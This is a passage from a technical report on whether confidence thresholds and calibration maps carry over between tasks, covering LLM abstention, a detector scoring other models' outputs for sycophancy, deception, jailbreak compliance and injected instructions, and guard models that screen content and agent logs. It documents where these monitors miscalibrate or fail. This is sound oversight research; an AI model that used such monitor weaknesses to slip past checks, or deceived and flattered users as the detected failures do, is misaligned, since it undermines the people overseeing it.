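A threshold transferred well in a test that reduced the number of video frames given to the model. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos. The model first received up to 18 frames from each video, then only six.

Ortiz fitted a threshold of 0.706 on the 18-frame answers for a 10% risk budget. This threshold gave a risk of 9.4% at 63.7% coverage with 18 frames, and 9.3% at 53.7% coverage with six. With fewer frames, the system kept its error rate steady by answering fewer questions, as an operator would want.

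Ortiz also moved a threshold of 0.705 in the other direction, from six frames to 18, with equally good results. This adds little evidence, because the model mostly output round confidence values such as 0.7 and 0.9, so both thresholds accepted the same answers.

A preset threshold of 0.9 also worked. Among answers with a stated confidence of at least 0.9, the error rate was 9.0% with 18 frames and 8.8% with six. An operator with a 10% error budget could therefore have used this threshold without a calibration map and stayed within budget in both conditions.

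Ortiz nevertheless interprets the results as a failure. The number of frames fell by two thirds, but median confidence stayed at 0.9 and the mean barely changed. In Ortiz's view, confidence would have fallen much more if it had reflected how much evidence was lost.

But confidence should follow accuracy, not the number of frames. Many of the questions could still be answered from six frames, and overall accuracy fell only from 76.4% to 72.6%. Mean confidence fell by almost as much, from 81.8% to 78.6%.

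Ortiz's concern has more support when the confidence comes from token probabilities. In a separate test with a different prompt, restricting the model to frames from the first half of the video reduced accuracy from 82.4% to 77.3%, but the mean probability of the chosen option fell only from 87.1% to 86.1%.

The favourable result is also uncertain, because with about 160 accepted answers in the six-frame condition, the true risk could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 15%. The average also hides opposite changes in different types of question. At a threshold of 0.71, when the model saw fewer frames, risk rose from 7.4% to 13.6% on questions about visible details but fell from 17.0% to 7.5% on questions about the order of events. These groups are small, but an operator could not assume that each type of question met the budget just because the average did.

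### Long answers and unanswerable questions

Thresholds can also transfer between similar tests of long-form writing. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) fitted thresholds on LongFact and reused them on FactScore, which also checks the factual claims in long answers. Risk on FactScore was broadly in line with the targets, especially the stricter ones, but the trade-off between risk and coverage was worse than on LongFact.

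*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a similar result for scores that rate individual claims. Using a threshold tuned on another dataset reduced performance by at most 0.028 compared with one tuned on the same dataset. The researchers caution that a threshold tuned for one scoring method may not be useful for another, because the methods produce different ranges of scores.

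In other cases, the ranking carries over but the threshold does not. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) used a model's internal activations to score whether a question could be answered. The score separated answerable from unanswerable questions on every dataset, but the best threshold differed between datasets. Choosing a new threshold for each dataset improved results by 2.7% to 23.7% without changing the score. Performance was then only 2.6% lower, on average, than with a score developed on the same dataset it was tested on. A score can therefore still be useful on a new dataset even if it performs poorly with the old threshold.

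### Preset thresholds with a calibration map from another task

The most direct way to test whether a threshold transfers is to fit a calibration map on one task, then apply the same map and a preset threshold to another. Terven and colleagues did this with Qwen3-14B. They calibrated P(True), the model's own estimate of the probability that its answer is correct, on 500 TriviaQA questions. They then applied thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85 to the calibrated scores on 2,000 other TriviaQA questions and 500 questions from NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions with short answers.

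They scored each threshold $\tau$ with the rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed, multiplied by $1-\tau$, which gives an average score of

$$U_\tau = \text{coverage} \times (\text{retained accuracy} - \tau).$$

This score is positive only if retained accuracy is above the threshold, so it directly tests whether a threshold of 0.85 gives at least 85% accuracy.

The two thresholds together gave an average coverage of 20.2% and a risk of 23.0% on TriviaQA. Terven and colleagues also trained a separate copy of the model to predict whether an answer was correct. This selector had higher coverage (30.9%) and lower risk (14.5%).

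On NQ-Open, both systems averaged below zero across the two thresholds, although the selector still did better. Each system's retained accuracy must therefore have been below the threshold in at least one of the two settings. The preset thresholds themselves failed, and a change in the mix of confidences cannot explain that.

Part of the shortfall may come from grading. Terven and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched a listed answer after standard formatting. If NQ-Open lists fewer acceptable wordings than TriviaQA, answers given with the same confidence would be marked correct less often on NQ-Open, even if they were right just as often.

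*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) also found that calibration on TriviaQA carried over poorly. Moon tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and compared a preset threshold on calibrated P(True) with the much cruder method of adding one line to the prompt that told the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain". At a stated threshold of 0.75, this line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%.

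When Moon calibrated P(True) on the test questions themselves, the preset threshold clearly beat the line added to the prompt at 0.5, but its advantage at 0.75 was uncertain. When the calibration map came from TriviaQA and the questions from PopQA, another set of factual questions, the preset threshold scored worse at 0.75 than the added line, which made the models refuse most questions. This comparison doesn't show whether accuracy fell below 75%, since a threshold could meet that target and still score lower than another method.

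A correction learned on one task can still improve calibration on another. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a correction called TAC on TriviaQA, PopQA and the science questions in SciQ. When the training and test questions came from different datasets, TAC reduced ECE by an average of 13.88 points compared with the raw scores.

The results varied by dataset pair. Transfer between TriviaQA and SciQ worked fairly well, but training TAC on SciQ and testing it on PopQA reduced AUROC by 6.04 points. TAC can therefore make the ranking worse, which a strictly increasing calibration map cannot do.

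### Preset thresholds with frontier models

The available tests of frontier models mostly use raw stated confidence. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked several frontier models to solve BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very difficult mathematics problems, and state their confidence in each answer. For each threshold $t$ between 0 and 1, the researchers checked whether at least a fraction $t$ of the answers with confidence $t$ or higher were correct.

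The frontier models met this condition at lower thresholds but not at the strictest ones. Accuracy rose more slowly than the threshold and was eventually lower than it. An operator with a small risk budget would therefore have exceeded that budget. The test has too few problems to show exactly where the failures began.

Wu, Liu and colleagues also tested some of the models on the short factual questions in SimpleQA. The table gives accuracy and a smoothed version of ECE for the two frontier models that appear in both sets of results.

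| Model | BeyondAIME: accuracy | BeyondAIME: calibration error | SimpleQA: accuracy | SimpleQA: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.160 | 43.8% | 0.098 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.4% | 0.431 | 54.5% | 0.451 |

These figures imply that GPT-5's mean confidence was at most 0.84 on the mathematics problems and at most 0.54 on the factual questions. On the questions it found harder, GPT-5 was much less confident than many other models are, but its calibration error was still large enough to matter for a strict budget.

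Gemini 2.5 Pro's calibration errors are almost as large as its error rates, which suggests that it was nearly certain of almost every answer. If so, a threshold of 0.9 would have accepted nearly every answer on both tests, and about 45% of those would have been wrong. The threshold would have behaved consistently across the two tasks, but it would have been useless for screening out wrong answers.

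These results use the raw confidence of 2025 models, so they don't show how well a preset threshold would work with newer models or with a calibration map from another task.

### Thresholds stated in the prompt

An operator can also state the threshold in the prompt and let the model decide whether to answer. Kalai and colleagues proposed this approach and, according to Moon, tested it in a case study of four frontier models. The models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored worse than a model that always abstains, so the answers they gave were correct less often than the threshold required.

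The smaller models in Moon's tests hardly responded to the stated threshold. With the added line that allowed them to reply "I abstain", raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered their average abstention rate by only 0.8 percentage points. They still barely responded when Moon gave them the probability that their answer was correct, so that they only had to compare two numbers. A high abstention rate therefore doesn't show that a model is following the threshold.

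The effect of a stated threshold can also depend on the prompt's wording. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers gave Gemma 3 27B a prompt they had used with GPT-4o. Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and on 34.4% at higher thresholds. They then tried 20 paraphrases of the prompt, and 13 of them made Gemma abstain on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%.

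## Do thresholds transfer for classifiers and detectors?

A detector estimates the probability that an input belongs to some class, such as "harmful", whereas the models in the previous section gave their confidence that their own answers were right. With two classes, a detector's confidence in its answer is the larger of the probability it estimates and one minus that probability. For example, a detector that gives a message a 5% chance of being harmful is 95% confident that the message is safe.

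With a single threshold, though, a detector never abstains. If an operator sets the threshold at 0.9, the detector flags every message that scores 0.9 or more and lets the rest through. Abstaining requires two thresholds. For example, the system could block messages above 0.9, pass those below 0.1 and send anything in between to a person.

If the score is calibrated, at least 90% of the messages that score above a threshold of 0.9 are harmful, for the same reason that retained accuracy is at least 90% when a model answers questions. This share is the detector's *precision*. The threshold alone doesn't determine *recall*, the share of all harmful messages that the detector flags. If calibrated scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a threshold of 0.9 gives 95% precision but only 19% recall.

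Prior shift, a change in how common the class is, also directly affects a detector. If 36% of messages were harmful in the calibration data but only 1% are harmful in live traffic, a live message that scores 0.9 has only a 14% chance of being harmful. An operator who blocked everything above 0.9 could then be blocking mostly harmless messages.

### One detector on many benchmarks

Jev, the commercial typed decision model mentioned earlier, is a good test case because its vendor trained it to return calibrated probabilities. Guo and colleagues used it in *Just Ask Jev* to detect ten kinds of alignment failure in the outputs of other language models. These include sycophancy (deferring to a user's mistaken view), deception, compliance with jailbreaks, and obeying instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document or tool result.

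The researchers turned 44 existing benchmarks into detection tasks. For each kind of failure, they ran a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters and had each benchmark's own scorer, either a fixed rule or another language model, label the outputs. This gave 7,193 labelled cases. Jev took each input and output and answered a templated yes-or-no question about whether the output showed the failure. Its probability of "yes" was the detection score.

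Six benchmarks had fewer than five cases in one of the two classes, and seven others didn't suit the yes-or-no template, which left 31 for the threshold analysis. Jev ranked the cases well on most of them, with a median AUROC of 0.886. On 25 of the 31, it beat both response length and a simple word-based classifier trained on labels from the same benchmark.

Jev's ECE was 0.047 when the benchmarks were pooled, far below the median of 0.168 on individual benchmarks. Some of the 0.168 is noise, since each benchmark has at most a few hundred cases. To measure the noise, Guo and colleagues kept Jev's probabilities and drew random labels according to them 1,000 times. The median ECE in these simulations was 0.074. On 24 of the 31 benchmarks, the real ECE was higher than in 95% of the simulations.

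The pooled figure looks good because errors in opposite directions cancel. Across a slightly larger collection of test files, Jev's mean probability was 0.344 and the actual share of failures was 0.362. Within individual files, the median gap between the two was 0.125. The share of failures ranged from 4% to 94% across the usable benchmarks, and a detector that processes one case at a time has no direct information about how common failures are in the benchmark the case came from.

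Calibration also varied with the kind of failure. ECE was 0.040 on jailbreaks and 0.546 on social bias, where Jev's mean probability was 0.351 but 90% of the cases were failures. The social bias labels depend on whether outputs about two demographic groups differ in a stereotyped way, and the researchers think the template question was about something else.

Calibration also depended on the answer format. Jev's probabilities were usually too close to the middle with a plain yes-or-no question, but usually too extreme when the same question came with the options "yes", "no" and "undetermined". A threshold fitted with one format would therefore be a poor choice for the other, even though Jev ranked the cases about equally well with both.

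### Why the best threshold for F1 is below 0.5

Guo and colleagues judged thresholds by *F1*, a common score for detectors that combines precision and recall. Let TP be the number of harmful inputs the detector flags, FP the number of harmless inputs it flags, and FN the number of harmful inputs it misses. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN} = \frac{2\,TP}{\text{number flagged} + \text{number harmful}}.$$

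The best threshold for F1 on a calibrated score is below 0.5, the point above which an input is more likely than not to be harmful. F1 doesn't count harmless inputs that are correctly passed, so flagging some inputs that are probably harmless can raise it.

To see where to stop, suppose a detector currently has an F1 of $F$ and could flag one more input, which has a probability $p$ of being harmful. Flagging it adds $2p$ to the top of the fraction on average and 1 to the bottom. A fraction rises when the ratio of the two additions is larger than the fraction itself, so F1 improves if

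$$2p > F \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{F}{2}.$$

The best threshold is therefore half of the best achievable F1, so it can reach 0.5 only if the detector makes no errors. Guo and colleagues cite a 2014 paper by Lipton and colleagues for this result.

The table shows the effect for calibrated scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, where half of the inputs are harmful.

| Threshold | Precision | Recall | F1 |
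|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 95% | 19% | 0.317 |
| 0.50 | 75% | 75% | 0.750 |
| 0.38 | 69% | 85% | 0.764 |
| 0.20 | 60% | 96% | 0.738 |
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 0.667 |

The best F1 is 0.764, at a threshold of 0.382. On another task, high scores might be rarer. If the number of inputs at each score falls linearly from a peak at 0 to zero at 1, only a third of the inputs are harmful, and the best threshold is about 0.32, even though the scores are still perfectly calibrated. So an operator who wants the highest F1 on every task has to adjust the threshold when the distribution of scores changes.

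An operator avoids this problem if it treats one kind of error as worse than the other by a fixed ratio. By the cost rule from earlier in the report, if a missed harmful message is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should flag any message with more than a 10% chance of being harmful. With calibrated scores, this threshold stays the same however common harmful messages are.

On Jev's 31 benchmarks, the median best threshold was 0.35, and the median F1 at the best threshold was 0.849. A calibrated detector with the same F1 would have its best threshold at half that value, or about 0.42. The way F1 works therefore explains about half of the gap between 0.35 and 0.5, and only the rest could be due to miscalibration.

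### What did a few labels add?

Jev's median F1 was 0.706 with a threshold of 0.5 on every benchmark. Fitting the threshold on ten randomly chosen labelled cases from each benchmark raised this to 0.793. More labels added little. The median was 0.797 with 20 labels and 0.803 with 50, although only 26 benchmarks were large enough for the 50-label test. Fitting on about half of each benchmark's labels and testing on the rest gave a median of 0.822.

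Guo and colleagues recommend fitting the threshold on ten labels, but in these medians the benefit depended heavily on where the labels came from.

| Source of the labels | Benchmarks | F1 at 0.5 | F1, ten labels | F1, half of the labels | F1 if everything is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validated | 8 | 0.721 | 0.684 | 0.694 | 0.536 |
| Language model, not validated | 16 | 0.767 | 0.819 | 0.825 | 0.595 |
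| Fixed rule, not validated | 4 | 0.535 | 0.829 | 0.906 | 0.597 |
| Known to be defective | 3 | 0.640 | 0.827 | 0.832 | 0.826 |
| All | 31 | 0.706 | 0.793 | 0.822 | 0.568 |

Validated labels either follow directly from a known correct answer or come from a scorer whose agreement with people has been measured. On the eight benchmarks with such labels, a threshold of 0.5 did as well as a fitted one, and fitting on ten labels lowered F1 by a median of 0.025. Most of the overall gain from fitting came from the four benchmarks scored by an unvalidated rule. On those four, Jev ranked the cases well (AUROC 0.963) but gave many failures a score below 0.5.

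The evidence for refitting is weakest where the labels are most trustworthy. These groups are small, so the contrast could partly be chance. A threshold fitted on unvalidated labels may also fit the scorer's biases.

A fitted threshold can also raise F1 a lot and still do no better than flagging every case. On a benchmark of reference letters written for men and women, it raised F1 from 0.125 to 0.817, but 70% of the cases were failures, so flagging every letter would have given 0.822. On four of the 31 benchmarks, the threshold fitted on half of the labels did no better than flagging everything. On six others, it did worse than a threshold of 0.5. F1 fell the most, from 0.706 to 0.550, on a privacy benchmark with only 18 failures among 98 cases.

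Correcting the probabilities without labels did not work. A standard method that estimates the new share of failures from the scores alone lowered the median F1 to 0.571 or 0.690, depending on the share it started from.

Jev's scores were more dependable for deciding which cases to send to a person, which requires only that they rank cases well. When the researchers kept only the half of cases with scores furthest from 0.5, median accuracy rose from 0.793 to 0.933. Social bias was again the exception, since Jev was wrong on all of the most confident tenth of its decisions there.

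### A different author or a different definition

One of the benchmarks, StrongREJECT, has human labels for a larger set of responses from four language models. Five people rated how much each response helped with a harmful request. Guo and colleagues measured agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. At a threshold of 0.5, Jev's kappa with the human labels was 0.809 over 1,360 responses, almost the same as the 0.811 of the benchmark's usual scorer.

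The average obscures how much Jev's results depended on which model wrote the responses. Jev's kappa was 0.874 on responses from an uncensored version of Mixtral and 0.668 on responses from GPT-3.5, where the usual scorer reached 0.790. Refitting the threshold for GPT-3.5 hardly helped, since even the best threshold in hindsight, 0.85, gave a kappa of only 0.688. Jev's AUROC on these responses was 0.928, close to the scorer's 0.938, so an overall measure of ranking would not have revealed the problem.

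*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found much larger differences in calibration depending on which of ten chat models wrote the responses. A *guard model* is a classifier that screens a chat model's prompts or responses for harmful content. Llama-Guard, one of the best known, had an ECE of 10.5% on responses from Llama 2 and 49.4% on responses from Solar. Temperature scaling reduced these only to 8.9% and 46.9%. For the newer Llama-Guard 2, ECE ranged from 5.8% to 39.4% across the same ten chat models. An operator who replaced the chat model could therefore need a new threshold even if the guard model stayed the same.

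A detector's task can also change while the texts stay the same, if the failure is defined differently. Jev's AUROC on one sycophancy benchmark was 0.540, close to chance, and giving Jev the correct answer to each question raised it to 0.941. But the benchmark's labels recorded whether the model's answer was wrong, regardless of what the user had said. When Guo and colleagues relabelled the cases by whether the answer had moved towards the user's suggestion, giving Jev the correct answers lowered AUROC from 0.712 to 0.288. Only 15 of the 150 answers had moved that way, so these figures are rough. Still, an operator who fitted a threshold on the original labels would have flagged wrong answers as sycophantic.

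### Moving a calibration map between guard models' tasks

Guard models often have poor raw calibration. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), seven existing guard models had average ECEs between 9.5% and 25.8% over seven benchmarks. Larger models weren't always better calibrated. ShieldGemma's average ECE was 11.9% with 9 billion parameters and 16.1% with 27 billion.

A calibration map can sometimes remove most of this error. *Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails* evaluates 18 guard models from four families on ten harm-detection benchmarks. Their raw ECE ranged from 6% to 28%, and temperature scaling, Platt scaling or isotonic regression brought it below 2.5% in most cases. The calibrated scores then determined which inputs a small guard passed to a larger one. A 2-billion-parameter guard paired with an 8-billion-parameter guard came within one percentage point of the larger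 guard's accuracy at 55% lower cost.

Those results don't show that a map transfers unless the researchers fitted it on some benchmarks and tested it on others. An ECE below 2.5% is about what the same maps achieved in earlier sections when the calibration and test examples came from one source, and it is much lower than the error in a test that applied a map to new tasks.

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *UniGuard*. They took 1,000 public safety cases and wrote each one in several forms, including a prompt, a response, a conversation and a log of an AI agent's actions. They trained a guard model with 0.6 billion parameters on these and fitted a temperature on a held-out part of the data. They then applied the same temperature to three outside benchmarks. ATBench contains long logs of agents' actions in an unfamiliar format. PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench test whether behaviour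 breaks a policy that comes with the input.

| Benchmark | ECE with no calibration step | ECE with the moved temperature |
|---|---|---|
| ATBench | 26.4% | 22.4% |
| PolicyGuardBench | 38.1% | 20.7% |
| DynaBench | 25.4% | 12.3% |

The transferred temperature reduced the error on all three, and by about half on two of them. But an average gap of 12 to 22 percentage points is far too large for an operator to read a threshold of 0.9 as 90% accuracy. The training data already included agent logs, so transfer to a completely unfamiliar kind of input could be even harder.

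Pham and colleagues also tested existing guard models and found much worse calibration on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. Qwen3Guard, built for prompts and responses, had an ECE between 2% and 9% on eight tests of that kind, but between 40% and 49% on the three outside benchmarks. PolicyGuard, built to detect policy violations, had an ECE of 15% and 8% on the two policy benchmarks and 45% on the agent logs. Every public guard model had an ECE above 30% on at least one of the three. Their classifications often got much worse too (Qwen3Guard's F1 on ATBench was only 0.098), so a new calibration map alone would not be enough for many of these models.

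Pham and colleagues also let the guard defer its less certain cases. It decided 34% to 42% of the cases on the three benchmarks without calibration, and 73% to 78% with a calibration term added to its training. They take this as a sign that the calibrated scores transfer better. But the uncalibrated guard had a higher F1 on the cases it decided, so part of the difference may be that it was stricter about which cases to decide.

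Some guard models give scores so close to 0 or 1 that there is little room to adjust a threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares a guard that gives its label immediately with one that first writes out its reasoning. The immediate guard had an ECE of 4.3%, which a single temperature reduced to 1.5%. For the reasoning guard, 99.8% of the scores were practically 0 or 1, because its reasoning had already settled on a verdict before it gave the label. Operators usually allow a guard to block only a small share of harmless messages. With that share limited to 1%, the reasoning guard kept only about a tenth of its recall.

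### Operators who fit a new threshold each time

Refitting the threshold on labels from each task avoids relying on transfer but requires more labelling. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) illustrates how well this can work when nothing changes. Its image classifier had 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Gogulapati chose thresholds that came with a risk certificate and tested them on 10,000 further images.

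Despite the name, the study includes no images that differ from the calibration set by design. Gogulapati states that the certificates hold only if future images come from the same population, and that the results show nothing about shifted data. They do give a baseline for an unchanged task:

| Labelled images | Coverage at a 5% risk budget, entropy | Coverage at a 5% risk budget, three signals combined |
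|---|---|---|
| 250 | 70.8% | none |
| 500 | 80.6% | 67.7% |
| 1,000 | 84.8% | 80.6% |

Entropy measures how evenly the classifier spreads its probability over the ten categories. The combined score added the classifier's top probability and a measure of how unusual the image was for its predicted category. With 1,000 labels, the threshold on entropy gave an actual risk of 2.05%, well below the 5% limit, because the certificate had to cover 315 candidate rules at once. To be certified under that requirement, a threshold must accept at least 171 calibration images, even if all of them are classified correctly, which is why 250 labels were too few for the weaker score.

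The combined score was worse than a combination without the measure of unusualness, even though it was slightly better calibrated. As an estimate of the probability of an error, it had an ECE of 0.019, compared with 0.026, but its AUROC was 0.881, compared with 0.924. An operator who compared the two only by ECE would have picked the one that lets fewer images through.

Industrial systems can follow the same approach for a long time. *SIRF* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company, uses to classify accounts as risky, benign or borderline. A wrong decision can penalise an innocent user, so the company needs high precision for the accounts that the system handles automatically. Wu and colleagues use labelled accounts to find the lowest threshold that reaches a target precision, such as 95% for risky accounts, separately for each model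 and class. They state that they never transfer a threshold from one model to another.

Their model was an 8-billion-parameter language model with extra training on the company's policies. On a test set of 1,000 accounts, it found 71.3% of the risky accounts at 95% precision, while the same model without the extra training found 56.2%. But the raw ECE was worse with the extra training, at 0.176 compared with 0.128. Platt scaling reduced ECE to 0.029 with the extra training and 0.038 without it, and left both recall figures unchanged because it preserves the ranking of accounts. Wu and colleagues conclude that they need a good ranking and can do without calibration, which is reasonable for a company that keeps refitting its thresholds.

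Recall at the strictest threshold was the most sensitive to a change in the prompt. Trimming the policy text shortened the whole prompt by 13% and barely changed overall accuracy or recall at 90% precision. But at 95% precision, recall fell from 71.3% to 66.9%, even with a refitted threshold. No model in the comparison found more than 19.2% of borderline accounts at 95% precision, so the company leaves that class to its existing process.

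In production, the company sets its cutoffs at extreme percentiles of the scores. These cutoffs control what share of accounts the system handles automatically, whatever the scores mean. If the scores became less reliable, precision could fall while that share stayed the same. Wu and colleagues report that the system has run for several months without losing precision, but they don't publish the exact thresholds or the number of accounts.

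They did test once whether thresholds carry over from one dataset to another. They had fitted and tested the thresholds on the same 1,000 accounts, which inflates the results, so they applied the thresholds unchanged to a separate set of 4,638 accounts. Precision for risky accounts was 95.7%, still above the target. But that set contained about 200 accounts from each of 24 categories, nearly all of them risky, so about nine in ten accounts were probably risky. The model's "risky" labels met both the 90% and 95% precision targets without any threshold, so the model found the same 79.5% of risky accounts under either target, and almost any threshold would have passed this check.

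## Can a threshold be corrected without labels from the new task?

Unlabelled inputs from a new task are usually easy to collect, and an operator can run the model on them to see how its confidence is distributed, but this isn't always enough to correct a threshold. On tasks A and C from earlier in the report, half of the answers had a confidence of 0.95 and half had 0.65, but the answers on C were less accurate. Suppose the two tasks also have identical inputs, and C differs only in having a stricter rule for what counts as correct. Without labels, the tasks then look the same, so any method has to choose the same threshold for both. With a 20% risk budget, the best threshold is 0.65 on A and 0.95 on C, so whatever threshold the method chooses will be wrong for at least one of them.

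Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove a general version of this. Suppose we know everything about the old task, including its labels, and the exact distribution of inputs on the new one. We can then calculate an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new task if and only if a further assumption determines how the new labels depend on the inputs.

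Knowing that the change is one of the two standard kinds, covariate shift or prior shift, isn't enough to correct a threshold without labels from the new task. Garg and colleagues show this with a mixture of two bell curves, but a detector with only two scores is a simpler example. On the old task, half of the messages are harmful. The detector gives a score of 0.8 to 80% of the harmful messages and 20% of the harmless ones, and a score of 0.2 to the rest, so it is calibrated. On the new task, the share of messages that score 0.8 rises from 50% to 68%.

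| | Harmful, all messages | Harmful, score of 0.8 | Harmful, score of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old task | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| New task, if only the mix of inputs changed | 61% | 80% | 20% |
| New task, if only the class frequencies changed | 80% | 94% | 50% |

An operator who wants to block messages with at least a 90% chance of being harmful should block those that score 0.8 if the cause is prior shift, but not if it is covariate shift. The unlabelled data here fit both explanations, though in other cases they can rule one out. For example, if 90% of the new messages scored 0.8, prior shift alone could not explain it, because only 80% would score 0.8 even if every message were harmful.

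### Reweighting the old examples

Under covariate shift, the chance of a correct answer to any given input stays the same. An operator can then keep using the old labels, but give each old example a weight,

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)},$$

so that an example counts double if inputs like it are twice as common on the new task. With $y_i = 1$ for a correct answer and $c_i$ for its confidence, the estimated risk at a threshold $\tau$ is

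$$\hat{R}_{\text{new}}(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i w(x_i)\,\mathbf{1}\{c_i \ge \tau\}\,(1-y_i)}{\sum_i w(x_i)\,\mathbf{1}\{c_i \ge \tau\}}.$$

The earlier model gave a confidence of 0.8 to both clear and ambiguous questions. Suppose an operator has 300 labelled answers at this confidence, 200 to clear questions (10 wrong) and 100 to ambiguous ones (50 wrong). The unweighted risk is 60/300, or 20%. If the share of clear questions falls from two thirds to one third on the new task, each clear question gets a weight of 0.5 and each ambiguous one a weight of 2. The weighted risk is then (5 + 100)/(100 + 200), or 35%, which is the true risk on the new task.

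The operator rarely knows these weights, but can estimate them by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the classifier gives an input a probability $\hat{p}$ of being new, the estimated weight is $\hat{p}/(1-\hat{p})$, up to a constant that cancels.

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, use such weights to restore a statistical guarantee. Conformal prediction gives a range of values that contains the true value with a chosen probability, such as 90%. In its simplest form, the method measures a model's errors on labelled examples and makes the range just wide enough to cover 90% of them, with a small adjustment for sample size. The guarantee holds for any model if the new case comes from the same population as those examples. Under covariate shift, Tibshirani and colleagues weight the errors when finding the 90% point,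 and prove that the guarantee still holds if the weights are exact.

They tested this on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, each described by five numbers. Without a shift, the ranges contained the true value 90.2% of the time. When they resampled the test data to favour certain input values, this fell to 82.2%. The exact weights raised it to 90.8%, and weights estimated from unlabelled inputs raised it to 91.0%.

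This was a favourable case because there were only five input variables and one of the two classifiers used to estimate the weights had exactly the right form for the shift. The guarantee also applies to all inputs taken together, whereas an operator using a threshold needs to know the error rate among the inputs the model answers.

A more basic requirement is overlap. Every kind of input that can occur on the new task must also occur on the old one, because no weight can make up for a kind with no labelled examples. Even when the tasks do overlap, a few examples may carry nearly all the weight. A common rule of thumb, which Tibshirani and colleagues use, gives the number of equally weighted examples that would be about as informative:

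$$\hat{n} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2}.$$

Suppose only 10 of 1,000 labelled questions are of a kind that makes up 90% of the new task. Each of those 10 gets a weight of 90, and each of the others about 0.1. The effective sample size is then about 12, far too few to fit a threshold on.

Different question sets can easily be this far apart. A classifier could probably separate school science questions from questions about common misconceptions almost perfectly, which would make the estimated weights extreme. In the wing test, one classifier sometimes assigned a probability of 1 that an input was new, which implies an infinite weight, so Tibshirani and colleagues capped its probabilities at 0.99. Poor overlap may also be why reweighting recovered so little of the lost coverage in the test by Salem and colleagues.

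Weighting on the confidence score alone can give more overlap, since two tasks may share a range of scores even if their questions have nothing in common. But it assumes that answers with the same score are equally accurate on both tasks, which is uncertain. These weights would correct a threshold moved from task A to task B, where only the mix of confidences changed. On task C, the weights would all equal 1 and leave the threshold unchanged.

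### Estimating new class frequencies

Under prior shift, only the class frequencies change. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) handles this case with the same kind of weights, based on how much more or less common each class has become. But without labels, the new frequencies are unknown.

The standard way to estimate them comes from Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002). In a later talk, Saerens and Decaestecker (2022), in *The old EM algorithm for quantification learning*, recall that they needed it to classify pixels in remote-sensing images by land cover. For two classes, let $\pi_0$ be the share of harmful messages on the old task. The algorithm has four steps:

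1. Set the current estimate $\pi$ of the new share to $\pi_0$.
2. Correct every score $s$ on the new task as if $\pi$ were the true share:

$$s' = \frac{s\,\pi/\pi_0}{s\,\pi/\pi_0 + (1-s)(1-\pi)/(1-\pi_0)}.$$

3. Replace $\pi$ with the average of the corrected scores.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until $\pi$ stops changing.

For the two-score detector, $\pi_0$ is 0.5, and 68% of the new messages score 0.8. In the first pass, step 2 changes nothing, and the average score is 0.68 × 0.8 + 0.32 × 0.2 = 0.608. In the second pass, harmful messages get a factor of 0.608/0.5 = 1.216 and harmless ones a factor of 0.392/0.5 = 0.784. A score of 0.8 becomes 0.973/(0.973 + 0.157) = 0.861.

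| Pass | Share at the start | A score of 0.8 becomes | A score of 0.2 becomes | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.608 |
| 2 | 0.608 | 0.861 | 0.279 | 0.675 |
| 3 | 0.675 | 0.893 | 0.342 | 0.716 |
| Limit | 0.800 | 0.941 | 0.500 | 0.800 |

The estimate after the first pass is correct under covariate shift, and the estimate that repeated passes converge to is correct under prior shift. If the change was a covariate shift, every pass after the first makes the scores worse. The operator would believe that messages scoring 0.8 were 94% likely to be harmful and block them all, when 20% were harmless.

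The scores must also be calibrated on the old task. If the detector were overconfident and gave the same messages scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the estimated share would settle at 72.5% instead of 80%. Poor calibration on the old task may explain why this correction lowered Jev's F1 in the previous section.

For a model that answers questions, the two classes can be "correct" and "wrong". In the evenly spread example, when accuracy falls from 75% to 50%, the algorithm's first estimate of the new accuracy would be the mean confidence, 0.722. With enough unlabelled answers, its estimate would reach 0.50. It needs many because about six unlabelled answers in this example carry as much information about accuracy as one labelled answer. Unlabelled answers carry almost no information about accuracy when right and wrong answers have nearly the same scores, as an AUROC near 0.5 suggests for several of the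 small models in Shen's study.

### Estimating accuracy from a fixed cut-off

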